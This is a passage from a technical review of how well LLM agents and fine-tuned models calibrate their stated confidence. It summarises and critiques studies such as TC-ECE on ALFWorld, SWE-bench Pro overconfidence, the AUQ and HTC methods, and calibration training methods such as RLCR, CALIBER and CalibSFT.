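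In a longer task, the right numbers to multiply are conditional. Let *q*ₖ be the chance that step *k* succeeds if all earlier steps did. Multiplying the *q*'s gives exactly the chance that every step succeeds. Calibrated confidence in a step instead averages out to *p*ₖ, how often that step succeeds overall. The two are related by

$$q_k = p_k + \rho_k\,\sigma_k\sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}$$

Here *R*ₖ₋₁ is the chance that all earlier steps succeeded, and ρₖ is the correlation between that event and success at step *k*. Suppose a step succeeds 95% of the time and the correlation is 0.1. The difference is 0.7 percentage points if the chance that all earlier steps succeeded is 90%, and 4.4 points if that chance is 20%. A weak correlation therefore matters more as a run gets longer. The argument assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which isn't true of agents that notice an error and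 try again.

Lin and colleagues measured how often an agent gets every step right on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. A planning program with access to the solution checked whether each step moved the agent further from its goal. For the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but all 20 were correct 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%. The product was too low because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

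Overconfidence in the individual steps can explain why agents are overconfident about whole tasks. This kind of dependence can't, because it makes the product of the step confidences too low. If an agent gives 95% confidence to each of ten steps that independently succeed 85% of the time, the product is 60%, but the task succeeds only 20% of the time. In a test with chains of four unrelated questions, multiplying the step confidences raised ECE from 0.16–0.20 for single steps to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition with measurably correlated errors, compounded overconfidence had an effect of 0.468 on the forecast, compared with 0.048 for dependence between steps.

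### Calibration at each point in a run

An agent can avoid multiplication by forecasting, at every step, whether the whole task will succeed. To score these forecasts, Lin and colleagues propose trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). It applies the ordinary ECE formula to the forecasts from every step, or checkpoint, of every run, comparing each forecast with the run's final outcome. If an agent forecasts 60%, 80% and 90% at the three steps of a run that fails, all three forecasts are compared with a failure. Long runs count for more because they have more checkpoints, so Lin and colleagues also report a version that gives every run equal weight.

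Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors that cancel out. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents, in at most six steps. The TC-ECE was 0.125, but the model's mean forecast was 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Isotonic regression cut the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Reporting the signed gap at each step reveals the problem and needs fewer runs than computing an ECE for each step.

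They also compared the stated forecasts with a baseline that uses only the step number. This baseline is a logistic regression fitted on labelled runs, and it gives all runs at the same step the same chance of success.

| Task and model | Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
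| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step-number baseline did better than the stated forecasts on every measure. Its lower TC-ECE is partly due to an unfair advantage, since the baseline learned from labelled runs and the stated forecasts did not. But a correction that preserves the order of the forecasts can't fix poor ranking, and isotonic regression raised Qwen3.5-9B's AUROC only to 0.549. For Llama, isotonic regression brought the TC-ECE almost to 0 by giving nearly every checkpoint the same forecast.

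On ALFWorld, the step number helps predict whether a run will succeed, because successful runs end early and failing ones continue towards the limit. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 and succeeded 14%. An agent that becomes more confident the longer it works will therefore give failing runs higher confidence than successful ones, which would produce an AUROC below 0.5, like Llama's.

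The results on HotpotQA were different. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences in the table could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, but had a TC-ECE more than 0.2 higher. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen and was overconfident at every step. Late forecasts were too high for all four combinations of model and task, although the evidence for Gemini comes from only 13 late checkpoints.

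An agent can also be underconfident about its next action while being overconfident about completing the task. On ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about their individual actions throughout the run, even late on, when their forecasts for the task were far too high. Correcting either estimate using the error in the other would therefore make that estimate worse.

A warning also has to come early to be useful. On ALFWorld, Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through a run, and Llama about a fifth. Their average confidence in the mistaken action was 0.86 and 0.84, respectively. In about 60% of runs with an error, the agent later returned to a point where the remaining plan was as short as before. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded after an error. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used to undo the error, though runs with errors were probably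 also harder to begin with.

### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for forecasts on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines of code in four files on average. One agent did the work, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read the code but not run it or see the test results. It made its estimates at different times:

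- Before the work, it saw the task and the existing code.
- During the work, it saw the steps taken so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished change to the code, called a patch.

In a variant of the final review, the prompt told the agent to find problems, such as unusual inputs the patch would mishandle, before estimating the chance of success. The table gives average forecasts, with AUROC in brackets.

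| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All the forecasts were far too high. The best Brier scores across the table's conditions were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude. Someone who knew each model's average success rate could have got better (lower) scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 by predicting that rate for every task.

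Seeing the finished patch did not help the agents tell successes from failures. For all three models, AUROC was higher before the work than after it. With only 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra information improved the estimates, as one would expect. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

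Forecasts made during a run fell as it progressed, with Claude's going from 58% to 37% to 17%. They fell by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the decline was nearly useless as a warning. This looks like the reverse of Lin and colleagues' late overconfidence, but the two studies measured different things. Lin and colleagues asked the working agent itself and scored its confidence at each step only on runs that lasted that long, and at later steps more of those runs were failing ones. Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge every run at fixed fractions of its length. A live monitor couldn't copy this schedule exactly, because nobody knows when a run is 25% complete until it has ended.

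The models' preference for their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were both more confident in GPT's patches. GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. Agreement between models would not have been a reliable check either. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

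### Whether looking for bugs adds information

The bug-finding prompt lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Any change that lowers every forecast would improve calibration when forecasts are this high. To find out whether the prompt did more than that, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far it lowered forecasts for patches that worked with how far it lowered them for patches that failed.

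| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failed patches | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered all forecasts about equally, so it added no information. Platt scaling the forecasts from the ordinary review would have the same effect with less compute, and Kaddour and colleagues report an ECE of 0.01 for it. They don't state whether they tested the correction on tasks that weren't used to fit it, so that figure may be too low. To be this accurate, the correction would also have to give nearly every patch a forecast close to 35%, because the original forecasts ranked the patches so poorly.

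For Gemini and Claude, confidence dropped more on failed patches, which is weak evidence that the prompt helped them find real faults. In one example, a failed patch was supposed to make a book's identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

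The bug-finding review took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary one. This is cheap compared with an engineer's time, but a team should first test on its own tasks whether the prompt changes the ranking of the forecasts. If it lowers every forecast by the same amount, a simple correction to the ordinary review's forecasts would achieve the same result without the extra $0.29 per task.

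### Token probabilities, repeated runs and self-assessment

Confidence methods developed for single answers have to be adapted before they can score a whole run. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared such adaptations on five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3. The agents used software tools over several turns of conversation, on 200 tasks from BFCL-v4 and 278 retail, airline and telecom customer-service tasks from τ²-bench.

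For token probabilities, they scored the tokens of each action and combined the turns by taking the first, the last, the lowest or the average. For self-assessment, the model read the record of its run up to its last action and gave either P(True) or a stated confidence. For resampling, the agent did each task three more times, and the score measured how similar the runs were. One such measure compares the sets of action types used in two runs:

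$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{types of action used in both runs}}{\text{types of action used in either run}}$$

If one run looks up an order, issues a refund and messages the customer, and another does the same without issuing the refund, their similarity is 2/3. The measure ignores details such as the amount of the refund. In another measure, a language model reads two runs and judges whether they reached the same outcome.

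| Source of confidence | Extra runs | Extra model calls | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 0 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Similarity of actions | 3 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Similarity of final messages | 3 | 6 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Outcome judged the same | 3 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

The averages are biased towards sources with several versions, because Bouchard and Chauhan used the best version for each combination of model and dataset. A user would not know in advance which version was best. Token probabilities had many versions, action similarity had four and the judged outcome had only one, so the judge's 0.686 is a fairer guide to what a user would get than the 0.705 for actions.

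Token probabilities were unreliable. With Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging them over turns gave an AUROC of 0.725. Changing only how the turns were combined lowered this to 0.228, so higher confidence went with a greater chance of failure. Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5.

Self-assessment is the best low-compute option, but its performance also varied by task. P(True) had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models on BFCL-v4, but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. The exact airline figures are unreliable because there were only 50 tasks, and most models had fewer than 15 successes or fewer than 15 failures.

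Repeated runs have the same weakness as repeated answers. With GPT-4o-mini on the telecom tasks, which it solved 11% of the time, judged agreement had an AUROC of only 0.34, because most comparisons were between two failures. Repeating whole runs also requires a copy of the environment, since an agent can't issue a real refund four times to check its consistency. Holding the record fixed and resampling only the next action avoids the need for a copy and takes less computation, but it reached an AUROC of at most 0.588 in a test on the airline tasks.

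### Search results and program errors

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the type of tool affects overconfidence. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after training it to use the tool. The table gives the model's average confidence in each condition on the questions it got wrong.

| Tool and questions | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
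|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool provides. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which signals a problem. A search nearly always returns some text, whether or not it answers the question. The text usually shares words with the question, and the model may wrongly treat the overlap as evidence for its answer.

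The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the difference could come from the subject rather than the tool. Its confidence on mathematics without a tool was already about 0.97, which left little room for an increase. Prompting it to use code also cut its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.2% to 4.4%, so the lower confidence may reflect how badly it used the tool. A better test would give the model both tools on the same questions, or return irrelevant search results and see whether its confidence still rose.

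Even with code, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was at least 0.87, so access to a tool that reports errors does not replace checking the answer.

### Agentic Uncertainty Quantification

The measurements so far only assess an agent's confidence. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use it to change what the agent does, without retraining the model. Their method, AUQ, works like this at each step:

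1. The agent proposes an action and writes down its confidence and the reasons for any doubt.
2. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent carries out the action.
3. If it is lower, the program returns the stated doubts to the model and tells it to address them. The model then writes three new proposals, each with a confidence, and can revise each one up to three times.
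4. The program groups matching proposals, scores each group, and carries out the action with the highest score.
5. The chosen action, its confidence and the reasons for doubt stay in the agent's context for later steps.

With *N* proposals, the score of action *a* is the sum of the confidences in the proposals that match it, divided by *N*:

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} c_i$$

Suppose an agent is looking for a pen. Of its three proposals, two are to open the drawer, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and one is to go to the desk, with a confidence of 0.95. Opening the drawer scores (0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.50 and going to the desk scores 0.95/3 ≈ 0.32, so the agent opens the drawer.

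In some tests the agent kept only its last five steps in context to save computation. If the best score was still below the threshold, the program restored the full history and repeated the reflection. Two matching proposals out of three can score at most 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.85 the program does this whenever the three proposals don't all agree.

The main tests used 140 ALFWorld tasks and 140 tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the table, ECE and AUROC compare the agent's confidence at the last step with the task's outcome.

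| Method | ALFWorld success | ECE | AUROC | WebShop success | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.913 | 29.3% | 0.335 | 0.863 |
| Vote among six proposals at every step | 69.5% | 0.185 | 0.948 | 37.1% | 0.225 | 0.861 |
| Doubts in memory only | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.963 | 31.4% | 0.185 | 0.865 |
| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.958 | 38.6% | 0.209 | 0.874 |
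| AUQ (both) | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.968 | 42.9% | 0.188 | 0.888 |

Keeping doubts in memory improved calibration the most, and reflection raised the success rate the most. The plain agent already had an AUROC of 0.913 on ALFWorld, far above the 0.533 and 0.293 that Lin and colleagues found there. By the last step, an agent can often see whether it has finished the job, so judging success then is much easier than predicting it partway through.

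On ALFWorld, AUQ solved 20 tasks that the plain agent failed and failed five that the plain agent solved. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. AUQ corrected 39% of the plain agent's failures and spoiled 6% of its successes. The paper's main text gives these rates as 14.3% and 3.6%, but those are shares of all 140 tasks. AUQ solved only about seven more tasks than the vote among six proposals, a difference that could be due to chance.

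Reflection can lead an agent to abandon a correct action. In one run, the agent had found the right pen, but then wondered whether it was a pencil, searched a drawer and ran out of steps. Reflection can also make the agent more confident in a bad plan, for example by raising its confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 on a task it then fails. Confidence often rose more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because the successful runs started with high confidence.

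The cost depends heavily on the threshold. These figures come from a separate test on the 140 ALFWorld tasks, with the full history in context.

| Threshold | Success | Total steps | Share of steps with reflection | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87.1% | 2,880 | 35.2% | 1,013 |
| 0.85 | 87.9% | 2,814 | 35.5% | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 92.1% | 2,717 | 77.3% | 2,097 |
| 0.95 | 90.0% | 2,661 | 82.8% | 2,201 |

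The paper labels the last column as calls to the language model, but the numbers match the steps that triggered reflection. If each reflection produces three proposals, as the method specifies, a threshold of 0.90 takes at least 9,000 calls, compared with about 5,800 at 0.85. The agent solved six more tasks with the extra 3,200 calls. Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.90 and argue that reflection can save computation by stopping hopeless runs early. Their table of computation use doesn't include an agent without reflection, so it doesn't show that reflection saves computation.

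AUQ can only respond to doubts that the agent expresses. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the models' average confidence at their first error was 0.84 to 0.86, around AUQ's default threshold of 0.85. If other models behave similarly, that threshold will miss many first errors, while 0.90 would catch more of them but would make the agent reflect on most steps. AUQ also works less well with models below about 7 billion parameters, which are worse at expressing uncertainty.

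On open-ended research reports, AUQ scored 51.97 out of 100 and an existing research agent scored 50.62. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reports for both systems and also graded them, so this small gain is weak evidence.

### Agentic Confidence Calibration

Three of the same researchers took a different approach that leaves the agent's behaviour alone. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, fit a small predictor to the token probabilities recorded during a run. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), summarizes each run in 48 numbers, called features, of four types:

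- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- its level at the first and last steps
- the run's structure, such as the number of steps and their length

A logistic regression then combines the features into one confidence score. It has the same form as Platt scaling, but uses a weighted sum of the 48 features instead of a single raw score, and it learns the weights from runs with known outcomes. One version of HTC keeps all 48 features, and a reduced version sets many weights to zero. A model this simple suits the problem because labelled runs are hard to collect in large numbers. Trained on 100 to 400 of them, HTC had lower and steadier errors than neural networks that took the token probabilities directly as input.

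The main experiments used agents that write Python code to call tools such as web search, and included up to 500 runs per dataset. The table gives ECE and then AUROC for three of the eight datasets: short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
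| Last step's token probabilities, temperature scaled | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC, all features | 0.075, 0.727 | 0.124, 0.704 | 0.072, 0.617 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, HTC was clearly better than the other methods at ranking runs, so the record of the run contains information that the last step alone doesn't. The large fall in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive because AUROC barely improved there, which means HTC mostly lowered confidence overall on questions the agent rarely got right. Platt scaling, which can lower a confidence from above 50% to below it, would have been a fairer baseline than temperature scaling, but the paper doesn't include it.

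The most useful features differed between tasks. The first and last steps mattered most on GPQA, while the weight was spread more evenly on SimpleQA. A predictor fitted on one kind of task may therefore fail on another. HTC fitted on SimpleQA did slightly better on HotpotQA than HTC fitted on HotpotQA (ECE 0.070 and 0.082). But on GPQA, HTC fitted on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.304, three times that of HTC fitted on GPQA. HTC fitted on multiple-choice exam questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam.

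To get around this, Zhang and colleagues fitted one predictor on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants that need planning and several tools. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a predictor fitted on GAIA itself. Its Brier score was slightly worse (0.245 compared with 0.233), and so was its AUROC (0.647 compared with 0.686). Giving every task a 50% chance of success would produce a Brier score of 0.25, so neither predictor was much use for deciding which GAIA answers to trust.

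HTC needs no extra calls to the language model. Fitting takes less than a second and scoring a run less than a millisecond. Most of the effort goes into the labelled runs, because someone has to run the agent hundreds of times and grade the results. In the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. The user also needs token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

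HTC scores finished runs, so its scores can help choose which results a person should check, but they can't help stop a mistake while the run is in progress. Some of its features, such as the total number of steps, exist only once a run has ended. Lin and colleagues found that adding the final length of the run to the step-number baseline raised its AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.562 to 0.645. A version of HTC for live monitoring wouldn't have this information, so the results on finished runs don't show how well it would work.

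### From benchmark runs to deployed agents

Deployed agents often lack the clear rules for success that benchmarks have. A patch passes or fails its tests, but nobody may ever check whether a research report missed an important source. TC-ECE and HTC both need final outcomes, so an operator can't apply them to ungraded work. Benchmark grades are also imperfect. In τ²-bench, a language model plays the customer, and Bouchard and Chauhan warn that some failures may be caused by the simulated customer rather than the agent.

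The step number predicted success so well on ALFWorld partly because failing runs continued until they reached the 50-step limit. Length and success would be related differently for an agent with no fixed limit, or one given harder jobs over time, so the predictor would have to be refitted on that agent's own logs.

Nor does a good forecast of failure tell an operator when to step in. Lin and colleagues define the value of intervening as

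$$\text{advantage} = \mathbb{E}[\text{utility} \mid \text{intervene}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{utility} \mid \text{continue}]$$

Suppose two agents each have a 40% chance of failing. One may have opened the wrong file, which takes a second to undo, while the other is about to send an email that may be going to the wrong person. Interrupting the second agent is far more useful. Most of the studies measure only how well confidence predicts failure. AUQ also uses confidence to guide the agent's actions, but in simulations where a wrong move wastes a few steps and affects nobody else.

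Acting on a confidence forecast also changes the data available for checking it. If a company stops every run whose forecast falls below 30%, it never learns how many of those runs would have succeeded. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off such controls during evaluation or correcting for the missing runs. Where failure is harmless, a company could let a small random share of the low-confidence runs finish and use their outcomes to check the forecasts.

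## Comparisons with fine-tuning for calibration

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, can teach the model to state better-calibrated confidence in the first place. Developers either show the model the confidence it should have stated or reward it for confidence that matches its accuracy. The gains are large on questions like those in the training data and smaller on other questions.

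### Supervised training on confidence targets

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. The target for each answer was the model's accuracy on that type of question. For example, if GPT-3 got 30% of three-digit subtractions right, the target for every three-digit subtraction was 30%. These targets are crude, because an easy case such as 10 × 10 gets the same low target as harder multiplications of its type.

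The training set had about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. The tests used multiplication and division problems, and questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

| Brier score | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| P(True) after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Token probability without fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.104 |
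| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Fine-tuned stated confidence did best on questions with several right answers, where a model splits its token probability among them. On multiplication and division, it did no better than giving every answer the same confidence, and the untrained token probability was clearly the best. Most of the gain did not require changing the weights, since the frozen GPT-3 with 50 examples in its prompt was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version.

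Later researchers set a target for each question. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers measure how consistently the model answers the question, then set the target to its accuracy at that level of consistency, plus or minus up to five points of random noise. For example, if the model were right on only 35% of the MMLU-Pro exam questions it answers with a consistency of 8 out of 10, the target for those questions would be about 35%. This resembles the recalibration of frozen models, except that the model learns to state the corrected number itself.

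### Rewarding accuracy and honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, which encourages overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from that point. With *y* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* as the confidence, the reward is

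$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The table gives the average reward for four things a model might do and shows each part of the reward separately.

| What the model does | Correctness alone | Squared error alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right, states 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gives the same answer, states 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
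| Gives an answer with a 40% chance, states 40% | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Gives an answer it knows is wrong, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correctness alone doesn't distinguish the first two rows. Squared error alone favours the last row, so a model trained only on that could learn to give wrong answers on purpose. The combined reward is highest for the best answer with an honest confidence. This holds in general, because an answer with a chance *p* of being right has an average reward of

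$$p^2 - (c - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the model states *p*, and what remains rises with *p*.

Some strictly proper scores don't work in place of the squared error. With the logarithmic penalty, the first row would average 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the 0 that the deliberately wrong answer would still get. Damani and colleagues show that a similar reward works with any bounded proper score, meaning one that limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

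The reward does little to encourage accuracy when stated confidence is very low. A right answer stated at 0% earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so a model that always states 0% earns nothing more by becoming more accurate.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often lacked information. ECE was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR, with accuracy of 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. RLCR also improved calibration on six other sets of questions, but its confidence was still off by an average of 21 points (an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 before training).

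With RLCR, the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to write the same analysis reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward.

Training can also make a model less accurate. In a second experiment, on mathematics, one version of the model was first fine-tuned on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis and then trained with RLCR. It had the lowest ECE on other subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A recalibration fitted to a frozen model can't make its answers worse in this way.

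### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it reasons, as a forecast of how often it solves such a problem, or after it answers, as a forecast of whether that answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains both. If a model solves a problem in five of eight attempts, the target before reasoning is 62.5% for all eight. The target after reasoning is 100% for the five right answers and 0% for the three wrong ones. The reward combines points for a right answer and a correct format with a squared-error term for each confidence.

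On a set of mathematics problems, CALIBER reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's ECE to 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR, and raised AUROC from 0.753 to 0.806. The two methods were nearly equal on a 30-billion-parameter model, with ECEs of 0.022 and 0.029 and AUROCs of 0.797 and 0.807. Finlay and colleagues used results on these same problems to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

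Results on other subjects give better support for matching the target to the moment. Finlay and colleagues trained another version with the two targets swapped. It did slightly better than CALIBER on mathematics with the smaller model, but had a higher ECE on the other three datasets with both models. On TriviaQA, the smaller model's ECE was 0.128 with swapped targets and 0.082 with matched ones.

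Even so, CALIBER's confidence on unfamiliar questions can be unreliable. On SimpleQA, where both models got about 5% of questions right, their ECEs were 0.30 and 0.40. On the science questions of GPQA, the smaller model had a Brier score of 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by giving its average accuracy, 38.2%, as its confidence every time.

CALIBER also needs a special training schedule. The confidence stated before reasoning has the same target in every attempt at a problem, so if the model states nearly the same confidence each time, the attempts earn nearly the same reward. This kind of reinforcement learning relies on differences between attempts, so the signal is weak, and the early confidences collapsed to a handful of values. To prevent this, Finlay and colleagues first trained only the early confidence, for 400 of the 500 steps with the smaller model.

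### When the model never tries low confidence

Confidence stated after reasoning has a similar problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so if a model never states 40%, training can't reinforce that answer even when it would have received a higher reward.

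Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes a model towards a confidence value with a strength at most proportional to how often the model already states that value. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 40%. If it states 40% half the time, training pushes it towards 40% about thirteen times as strongly as if it states 40% 2% of the time.

RLCR showed this limit when Wang and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B. ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly moved probability among a few confidence values it used often. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

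CalibSFT is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 60%, so right answers get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%, and the targets average 60% over the 50 answers. The training set has equal numbers of answers at each target value, which makes the model use the whole scale. Wrong answers train only the confidence, so the model doesn't learn to imitate faulty reasoning.

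Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT with five reinforcement-learning methods on eight mathematics and eight general benchmarks. CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five methods on both groups of benchmarks. The table shows the results with RLCR.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics ECE | Mathematics AUROC | General ECE | General AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
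| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The supervised stage alone lowered AUROC on general questions from 0.657 to 0.612. The model learned to be less confident overall but became worse at ranking its answers on subjects it hadn't trained on.

A preregistered experiment also failed because it had too few low-confidence examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. The number of right answers set the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training the model on false answers, the plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right. This left 1,107 questions, mostly with a target of 95%, so the model learned to state 95%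 for every question. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the preregistered plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from matching the targets to their questions. But the model now stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was still 7.5 points below the original model's.

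The paper describes the method as compressing ten answers into one confidence and compares it with a "self-consistency" score that has an AUROC of 0.999. That score counts how many of the ten answers are correct, which requires the answer key, so users couldn't calculate it for a new question. A fairer comparison would be how often the ten answers agree with each other.

### What trained confidence tracks on new questions

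Training might teach a model to recognize its own errors, or only to use a signal that usually accompanies correct answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by training each of ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that it would choose the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models were tested on different topics from those used in this training.

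After training, the prediction had an average correlation of 0.73 with the true probability, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the untrained models stated. This comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because a probe read the trained prediction from the model's activations, while the untrained models gave theirs in text.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, calculated from the entropy *H* of its probabilities for the *M* options:

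$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

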